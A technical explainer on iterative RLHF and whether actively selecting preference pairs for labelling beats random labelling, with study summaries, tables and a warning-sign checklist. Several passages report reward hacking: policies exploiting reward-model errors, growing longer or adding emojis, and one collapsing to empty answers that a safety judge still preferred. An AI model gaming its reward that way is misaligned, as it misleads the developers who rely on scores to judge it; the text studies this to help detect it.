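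For each new version of the policy, Nie and colleagues start again from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, and apply supervised fine-tuning. They retain some of the progress from earlier versions through the fine-tuning examples. To produce some of these examples, a pool of candidate models responds to recent user messages, and the latest reward model is used to select the highest-scoring responses. If an earlier version developed an unwanted behavior, the developers can filter it out of the examples, which is much easier than removing it from the policy's parameters.

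A policy that continues training from one round to the next also needs a reference for its KL penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, which after an update on fresh labels is near the latest policy. Ackermann and colleagues therefore move the reference at each stage. Moving it doesn't limit how far the policy can drift in total over many rounds, so errors that don't show up in the labels can accumulate.

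Asghari and colleagues use a reference that moves gradually. After each update, the reference's parameters become η times their old values plus 1 − η times the policy's. When η is 0.99, the policies from the last 69 updates make up about half of this average. Nie and colleagues use the same kind of moving average.

A KL penalty may not prevent the policy from forgetting other skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the policy learns from its own responses. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting when models that handle both images and text learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. The KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting, and it made new tasks harder to learn. The penalty covers only the prompts in the current training set, so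 it indicates forgetting on earlier tasks only if those tasks are similar to the current ones. A developer who buys labels mostly for first aid prompts should therefore train the policy on the full range of prompts.

### Reinforcement learning or DPO

The policy can train against the updated reward model with reinforcement learning, or directly on the new pairs with DPO. A thousand pairs is a small training set for a policy, but a reward model trained on them can score any number of new responses. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model, and their best attempt did much worse than the version with a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO did better than reinforcement learning when labels were scarce and worse when they were plentiful. DPO also got worse with longer training.

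Nie and colleagues use a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety or style problems, and reinforcement learning as the main training method. They also compared two forms of reinforcement learning, online DPO and GRPO, in an A/B test, which assigns users to one version or the other at random. Online DPO learns from pairs of the policy's current responses, while GRPO learns from the scores of a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO raised engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the characters, by 1.5% relative to online DPO.

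PPO relies on a value function, a network that predicts the reward to expect for a prompt, and its predictions are wrong once the reward model is replaced. Ackermann and colleagues therefore reset this network and the optimiser's record of past gradients. They tried retraining the reward model after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples, and the longest interval worked best because the new value function is inaccurate at first. GRPO has no value function, so this argument for long intervals does not apply to it.

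### Starting the second round

The developer now samples from the updated policy and flags its responses with the updated reward model. The padding may be gone, but the responses could show a new pattern, such as opening with praise for the question every time, so the old flags and thresholds are no longer reliable.

For example, suppose that in the first round an ensemble's score differences had a spread above 2 on 10% of pairs. After retraining, all the differences are 1.5 times as large, so a threshold of 2 is now equivalent to 1.33 on the old scale. If the spreads follow an exponential distribution, the threshold now flags about 22% of pairs, although the ensemble's members agree as much as before about which response is better.

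Flagging the top 10% of each new pool works even if the scale of the scores changes between rounds, but it still flags 10% when the reward model has few errors left. The developer therefore also needs the error rate on random pairs to judge whether the flagged pairs are still worth paying to label. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking how the distribution of scores changes, and storing thresholds and normalisation settings with the reward model version they belong to.

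Ranking prompts by raw reward is unreliable even within a single round. A common rule is to train on the prompts with the lowest average scores, assuming they are the hardest. Nie and colleagues found that long conversations received lower scores whatever their difficulty, and that the rule picked roleplay and romantic prompts four times as often as it should have. This happens because Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's scores with an arbitrary offset. They instead choose the prompts whose responses vary most in score, since the offset doesn't affect that variation.

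The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, may need adjusting too. If it is too low, the responses resemble one another and few pairs are worth labelling. *Llama 2* (2023) found that the best temperature changed over successive rounds. For a policy after RLHF, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 responses.

Prompts also go out of date in a chat product, because each one includes the model's earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model and one on conversations with its predecessors. The policy trained on the recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, and 1.6% higher engagement breadth.

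### Evidence from repeated rounds

Anthropic trained an early version of its assistant in repeated rounds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward model was unreliable at high scores, where it had few examples. They then collected new comparisons on responses from their RLHF policies, added them to the data and trained new models from scratch in each iteration. The new comparisons included many more high-quality responses, and people preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the original data. The new policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the test was not quite even.

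Meta did something similar for Llama 2, training five successive versions as new batches of labels arrived. Neither company released everything needed to reproduce its results. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) later published an open recipe.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that repeated rounds can work even when no set of reward scores can represent people's preferences. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their method learns a preference model that compares two responses directly. In each round, one policy makes the best use of the labels so far, and a second generates responses that the preference model is most uncertain how to compare with the first policy's.

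The method needs T rounds to come within ε of the best achievable result. T depends mainly on how complicated the possible preferences are, and each round needs a number of labels roughly proportional to T/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many labels per round, but few if any extra rounds. The proof assumes that the preference model can represent the true preferences.

A simplified version of the method was tested on a policy with 7 billion parameters. Each of three rounds retrained the preference model on all the labels so far and restarted the policy from its first checkpoint. The final policy won 17.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for a baseline trained the same way but with labels only on the starting policy's responses. Part of the gain may come from extra labels, because the method used three comparisons per prompt, in a tournament among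 four responses, while the baseline used one.

Later theoretical work focuses on which responses to sample. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that ordinary iterated RLHF relies on the policy's randomness to produce informative responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a sampling scheme whose total loss during learning grows only polynomially with each of the model's parameters. A training loop that sends only some examples for human labels could use either idea to generate the pool it selects from.

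### When to stop

Each round needs two stopping decisions: when to end the policy's training, and whether to pay for another round.

Meta's twelfth version shows what can happen when a policy trains for too long. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred its responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The twelfth version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat 65% as the limit, and investigate whenever the two reward models diverge. The 65% limit is based on a handful of versions of one product, but any developer can check a policy against a second reward model trained on different data.

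Engagement is also a doubtful measure of quality, because people may spend more time with a character that flatters them. A developer who wants correct answers would need the oracle to compare the old and new policies on random prompts.

Saving intermediate checkpoints is worthwhile because the last policy is not always the best. Ye and colleagues guarantee that at least one round produces a good policy, and their method picks it with a validation set. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate, gave worse results than changing the training signal. Originally, a response with a 70% chance of beating its rival had a signal of +0.2, and the rival had −0.2. After they added a small positive constant to both signals, the collapse no longer occurred.

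To decide whether to run another round, the developer can test the two latest reward models on new random pairs before training on them. Suppose that, out of 200 such pairs, only the newer model is right on 24 and only the older model is right on 10. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only 2% to 3% of the time, so the last round's labels probably helped. If the split is close to even for two rounds in a row, and the reward model misjudges flagged pairs no more often than random ones, the developer has little reason to buy another batch of the same kind. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, most of the improvement had come by the third round. Meta's developers continued for much longer, but their users and product kept changing.

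Noisy test labels can hide an improvement in a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair and tested reward models before and after training. Accuracy barely changed when measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, going from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%, but it rose from 66.8% to about 71% on the pairs where all three annotators agreed. A developer who had used single labels could have concluded that the training had failed and stopped too early.

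A lack of flagged examples is a poor reason to stop. In SHF-CAS, for instance, conflicts can disappear because the policy has learned the reward model's errors. If a bad habit persists, more labels may not fix it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they had to clean up the training prompts.

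### Refreshing the reward model without new labels

Two methods are meant to keep the reward model up to date between rounds of labelling. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old labels, and Reward Learning on Policy (RLP) adds information from the new policy's unlabelled responses.

In Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy correction, each labelled pair has the weight

w = π(A) π(B) / (π₁(A) π₁(B)),

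where π is the current policy, π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses, and A and B are the two responses. With unlimited data, training on the weighted pairs gives the same reward model as training on fresh labels from the current policy. With real data, the weights are far too uneven. If the current policy has become e^100 times less likely to write each response in one pair, and e^10 times more likely to write each response in another, the second pair counts e^220 times as much as the first. A few pairs would decide everything.

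Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 and limit the largest ones. Raising them to this power alone turns the two weights in this example into 0.82 and 1.02. The retrained reward model may then differ little from the old one, which fits the earlier finding that moving the KL reference produced much of the improvement. In single runs, the full method's win rate exceeded that from moving the reference alone by only about one percentage point after two stages and about four after three. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the method also raised the win rate, from 57.0% under PPO to 70.4%.

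In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) propose two versions of RLP. Both retrain the reward model and then restart the policy. One version treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of the same content, and trains the reward model to represent what they have in common. This could make the reward model worse at its main task of telling a better response from a worse one.

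The other version invents preference labels.

1. The policy writes ten responses to an instruction.
2. The program groups responses that have the same meaning.
3. If the largest group contains a big enough share of the ten, its highest-scoring response becomes the winner of a new pair. Otherwise, the program skips the instruction.
4. A random response from outside that group becomes the loser.

This can help when most of the policy's answers are right and the errors are scattered. But a padded answer and its concise version mean the same thing, so they are put in the same group, and the old reward model picks the padded one. The new labels would then reinforce the old reward model's preference for padding.

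On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions, the version with invented labels won 57.4% of human comparisons with an older OpenAI model, and PPO won 55.1%. At that sample size, each figure has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, so the difference could be chance. The differences on two smaller sets were in the same direction.

Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with this version of RLP. The table shows win rates against reference responses, measured with the gold reward model.

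| Task | Policy | PPO | RLP | Off-policy correction, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

RLP did worse than plain PPO in three of the four tests. These figures may understate how well RLP can perform, because Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own implementation of it, and its results on the first row varied widely between three runs. Only the first row averages several runs.

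*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* changes the reward model more often, with a light update after every policy step based on feedback from the policy itself. The risk with such updates is that, without outside information, the policy and reward model can both settle on the same shortcut, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as a risk whenever the two adapt to each other.

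Off-policy correction is less exposed to this risk because all its labels come from the oracle. It can also be combined with the selective loop, whose labelled responses come from a different policy in each round. When sampling each response, the developer needs to record its log-probability under the policy that generated it, so that the weights can be computed later.

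## Testing whether selection beats random labelling

Collecting human labels for selected examples can improve both the policy and the reward model even if the selection method is no better than chance, because fresh labels on the current policy's responses usually help however the developer picks them. To measure what selection adds, the developer has to run a second training loop that uses the same number of labels on randomly drawn pairs. Selection beats this random baseline in some studies but not in others.

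### Setting up the comparison

The selective and random loops start from the same policy and reward model, receive the same number of labels and train for the same number of steps. In the first round they also draw from the same pool. After that, each loop has its own policy, so their pools differ and the developer can match only the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the filters. If the selective loop discards near-duplicates and garbled text before selection, the random loop should too, or the filter's benefit will be mistaken for a benefit of selection. Both loops should also use the same extra training techniques. In the RLTHF experiments, the random baseline apparently lacked the repeated labels and the buffer that produced most of the gain.

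The budget should count all annotation work the developer pays for, including second opinions and skipped pairs, because flagged pairs probably lead to more of both.

Three runs of each loop are rarely enough to tell whether selection beats random labelling. Win rates often vary by about 2.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) between runs that differ only in their random seed. With three runs of each loop, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages is about ±5.7 points. With ten runs of each, it narrows to about ±2.3 points.

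### Measuring both models

The developer can compare the two loops' reward models in the same way as two successive ones. The test uses random oracle-labelled pairs that neither model has trained on, half from each loop's current policy. Suppose the models disagree on 60 of 400 pairs, and the selective loop's model is right on 36 of them. Its accuracy is then 3 points higher, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. With 1,000 pairs and the same rates, the disagreements split 90 to 60, and that probability falls to about 2%.

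A public benchmark is a poor substitute for this sample. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models whose accuracy on its test ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%. The policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on downstream tests, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark accuracy and the reward rose steadily in training under both, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

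Part of the explanation is that ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors do no harm to policy training and a few help it. Accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm usually predicted policy performance better, though the correlation could still be weak. The developer therefore has to evaluate the policy as well as the reward model.

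The judge that grades the final policy should have had no part in training. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs for a reward model and graded the final policy. Adding pairs written by a stronger model to pairs written by the policy's base model raised the win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%. On HealthBench, a medical test with more objective criteria, the score stayed at 0.30. The extra pairs had apparently trained the reward model to match GPT-4.1's preferences without improving the answers. Tests with fixed answers are also useful because they can reveal damage that preference judges miss.

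### Early tests

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared selecting pairs of clips for labelling with choosing them at random. Their program normally drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which three reward models' predictions varied most. For the baseline, they repeated the training with random pairs. They averaged five runs of 700 labels on each simulated robotics task and three runs of 5,500 labels on each video game. The task's true score both supplied the labels and graded the agents, which is harmless here because the score was the actual goal.

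Choosing examples by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, interpret the results as showing that fewer labels were needed on about three quarters of the tasks. Uneven results are not surprising, because by the formula given earlier, a variance estimated from three models has a relative error of 100%.

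Gleave and Irving then tried selection on a language model. Their reward model had 417 million parameters and learned from 4,096 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. For each label, the program drew 16 pairs at random from an existing dataset and picked one. They tested three ways of picking:

- the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%
- the pair that a randomly chosen member of an ensemble scored highest
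- the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most

Over five seeds, none of them significantly beat a random choice, either on Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human annotators with a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the exact probability behind every label, so they could measure each ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. They also found that the randomness of human choices differed a lot from pair to pair, which would explain why the 50% rule failed, since it selects the pairs with the noisiest labels.

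This was a hard setting for any selection rule. A reward model of this size agreed with the annotators only 61.8% of the time even when trained on all 92,858 comparisons, which left little room between chance and the best achievable result. Gleave and Irving also point out that newly written pairs might have been more informative than the existing ones. They trained no policy, so the reward model was never tested on responses from a policy that had moved away from the reward model's training data.

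### Random selection in online DPO

Lee and colleagues tested selection with recent models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used online DPO with labels from a judge model. Their active rule first kept the prompts on which the policy had the highest entropy. From those prompts, it then kept the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the reward that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities. The random baseline drew pairs uniformly, with the same number of labels and the same 625 training steps.

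The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were harmlessness and helpfulness, both with prompts from Anthropic's conversations, and answering general instructions from UltraFeedback. The judges were three reward models (the small DeBERTa, and the larger Skywork and safety-trained Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The table shows six of the 27 combinations. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's. The benchmark change is the average change in accuracy on seven standard tests, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three seeds in brackets.

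| Task | Policy | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 (15.90) | +0.06 (0.36) |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 (0.30) | +0.71 (0.17) |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 (4.68) | −0.36 (0.23) |
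| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 (0.10) | +0.05 (0.03) |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 (0.57) | −9.42 (18.90) |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 (15.78) | −9.50 (14.57) |

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no consistent benefit. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took 20.2 times as long with active selection, at 180.93 seconds compared with 8.95 for random selection.

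Active selection looks best for Gemma-2B on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, where benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection and rose by 0.06 under active selection. The standard deviation under random selection was 15.90 over three runs, so one run probably lost about 28 points while the other two barely changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models, but the last two rows of the table show that collapses also occurred under active selection. The average loss exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. If one bad run caused each of these losses, there were six collapses in 81 runs under random selection and three in 81 under active selection, a difference that chance could easily produce.

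The win rate did not always fall when a policy collapsed. When Gemma-2B trained against Beaver, the average length of its answers fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet its win rate rose above 70%. An empty answer can't be harmful, which is presumably why a safety-trained judge preferred it.

These results count against only one rule, which is questionable. The policy already ranks a pair confidently when the gap in implicit reward is large. If the label agrees with that ranking, DPO learns little from the pair, and at a gap of 3 the training signal is less than a tenth of what it is for a tie. The entropy estimate also adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so it probably favours prompts with long answers. The experiments did not test most of the methods described earlier, since they included no ensemble, no out-of-distribution flags and no separate reward model to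 retrain. Oh and colleagues also note that larger policies might behave differently.

### A gain over random routing

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, found a benefit with a similar control. Their method works on batches of 128 prompts.

1. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 reward heads on a shared backbone votes, each head choosing its favourite response.
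3. The program computes the entropy of the votes for each prompt. It is 0 if the vote is unanimous and 0.69 if two responses get ten votes each.
4. It splits the batch at the point that best separates high entropies from low ones.
5. The oracle labels one pair for each prompt above the split, and the ensemble labels one pair for each prompt below it.
6. The policy trains by DPO on all the pairs, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's labels.

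The random baseline sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but picked them at random. Everything else was the same. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, routing by votes gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels, and it did better over the whole curve in each of three paired runs. If the two methods were equally good, routing by votes would still win all three runs one time in eight.

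The reward model that supplied the oracle's labels also graded this comparison. Singhal and colleagues used an outside judge, GPT-4 Turbo, to compare their method with SEA, an earlier method with its own form of active selection, and the difference was less clear. On the same Llama model, their method's win rate was 11.7% and SEA's was 11.5%, with standard errors of about half a point, although SEA used 45,300 oracle labels and theirs used 27,300. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method's lead was more convincing, at 15.3% to 14.2%. They did not use GPT-4 Turbo to grade the random-routing version.

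In another experiment, they fixed the share of prompts sent to the oracle, still choosing those with the most divided votes. Sending 15% used 10,400 labels and reached a win rate of 66.2%, while sending 65% used 39,800 labels and reached 66.8%. These were single runs, but they suggest that the number of oracle labels hardly mattered in this range. If so, a random 15% of prompts might do just as well, and testing that is the obvious next control.

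### Why the results differ

A selection rule has more room to beat random labelling when the pool of candidates is varied. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 pairs of paths through a simulated maze. Random selection did slightly better than ensemble disagreement when the pool was one person's 100 pairs, and slightly worse when it was all 600. Melikidze and colleagues, who found large gains for policies trained with DPO, used responses from 30 models of very different quality. Responses sampled from a single policy, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, are more alike, so choosing pairs at random loses less. But Singhal and colleagues found a gain with responses from a single policy, so selection can still help when the pool is narrow.

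The rules also measure different things. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested ways to choose which prompts get a more expensive judgement, with enough budget for a quarter of them. Choosing the prompts where the cheap judge's scores for the responses were closest closed only 5% of the gap between random and ideal choices, because a small margin can simply mean that the prompt is difficult. Asking the cheap judge for a confidence interval and choosing the prompts with the widest ones closed 26%, and judging the same response several times worked about as well. This fits with the gain over random routing that Xu and colleagues found using a distance-aware measure. The gain from a better measure can still be small. On simulated control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times the size of the budget and did only modestly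 better than with uniform sampling. Showing the annotator more behaviour in each query helped much more.

Several results favouring selection come from experiments in which one model both labels and grades. Asghari and colleagues compared labelling the most uncertain pair of the 16 responses with labelling a random pair, which is the right control. Selection won, but the simulated annotator that supplied the labels also graded the policies. One model also did both jobs in half the SHF-CAS comparisons. The random baseline uses the same labeller, but this setup can still favour a selection rule that finds pairs revealing the judge's quirks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also mostly used one judge for both jobs, and random selection was still competitive.

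Selection can also improve more on random labelling when the reward model is out of date on some kinds of examples and accurate on others. The reward model in the SHF-CAS safety experiment had been trained on only one of the policy's seven categories of harm, so its errors were concentrated. Gleave and Irving tested on data much like their training data, where errors are spread more evenly.

Finally, studies differ in whether they evaluate the reward model or the policy. Gleave and Irving evaluated only reward models, and Oh and colleagues evaluated only policies. Melikidze and colleagues evaluated both and found that the selection rules ranked differently on each. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the other.

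### When selection pays for itself

Even a rule that saves labels can lose money, because the program has to score every candidate to choose a few. Selection pays if

number of candidates × cost of scoring one < number of labels saved × price of a label.

Suppose a developer would need 2,000 random labels at $5 each, and selection gives the same result with 1,500, saving $2,500 on labelling. If the developer scores 10,000 candidates to find those 1,500, selection saves money overall only if scoring costs less than $0.25 per candidate, including the cost of generating responses that nobody labels. That limit falls quickly if the selected pairs take longer to judge. At $6 per selected pair, the 1,500 labels cost $9,000, the saving shrinks to $1,000, and scoring has to cost less than $0.10 per candidate.

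Whether active selection saves money depends more on the price of a label than on the extra computing time. The active rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* added 172 seconds of GPU time per cycle, or about 14 cents at an assumed $3 an hour. With human labels at $5, saving one label every 35 cycles would have covered that, but the rule saved none. Over three runs, Singhal and colleagues' method used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 oracle labels, while ordinary online DPO used about 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. At $3 an hour, the extra 93 hours cost $279 and saved 110,200 labels, which is about a quarter of a cent per label. A human label costs far more than that, but GPT-5.2 labelled short comments for a tenth of a cent each, and at that price the method would lose money.

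The saving is hard to verify. Under Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, going from 2,000 random labels to 1,500 would reduce the achievable gain by only about 2%. If training raises the win rate from 50% to 65%, that is a loss of 0.3 percentage points, far too small to detect even with ten runs of each loop. So if 1,500 selected labels appear to match 2,000 random ones, 1,500 random labels might have appeared to do the same. Running a third loop with 1,500 random labels would guard against wrongly crediting selection with the saving.

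The 1,000 labelled pairs for comparing reward models cost $5,000 at $5 each. If scoring costs $0.05 per candidate, selection saves $2,000 per batch, so the developer needs three batches to recover the cost of the test set alone. The developer can add the labels bought for the random loop to the training data afterwards. Someone who plans to buy only one or two batches should probably label random pairs and skip the test.

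### Signs of failure

Some problems are visible before an outside judge has graded anything. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept their length much more stable. A developer who logs response length at every checkpoint would notice this early. The table lists warning signs for either loop, with a likely cause and a check for each.

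| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but an outside judge sees no improvement | Overoptimisation | Have the oracle compare the new policy with an earlier checkpoint on random prompts |
| Responses get longer every round | The reward model overrates length | Compare win rates among answers of similar length, and label some long-short pairs |
| Responses shrink or disappear while the win rate rises | The judge prefers saying nothing to taking a risk | Count empty answers and read a sample at each checkpoint |
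| Benchmark accuracy varies widely between seeds | One run has collapsed | Report every run separately, and repeat the experiment with more seeds |
| The selective loop wins only according to the judge that labelled its pairs | The reward model has learned that judge's quirks | Grade again with a different judge or with people |
| The reward model misjudges flagged pairs no more often than random ones | The flag responds to something other than error, such as length or topic | Try another flag, and spend more of the budget on random pairs |
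| Annotators often disagree about flagged pairs | The flag finds close calls and matters of taste | Get second labels on 100 flagged and 100 random pairs |
| Most flags fall on one subject or on garbled text | The uncertainty estimate is unreliable there | Count flags per cluster, and cap the labels for each |
| Flags become rare | The reward model has improved, or the policy has learned its errors | Measure the error rate on random pairs from the current policy |
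| The reward model improves but the policy does not | The labels correct errors that the policy never exploits | Test the reward model on the responses it scores highest |
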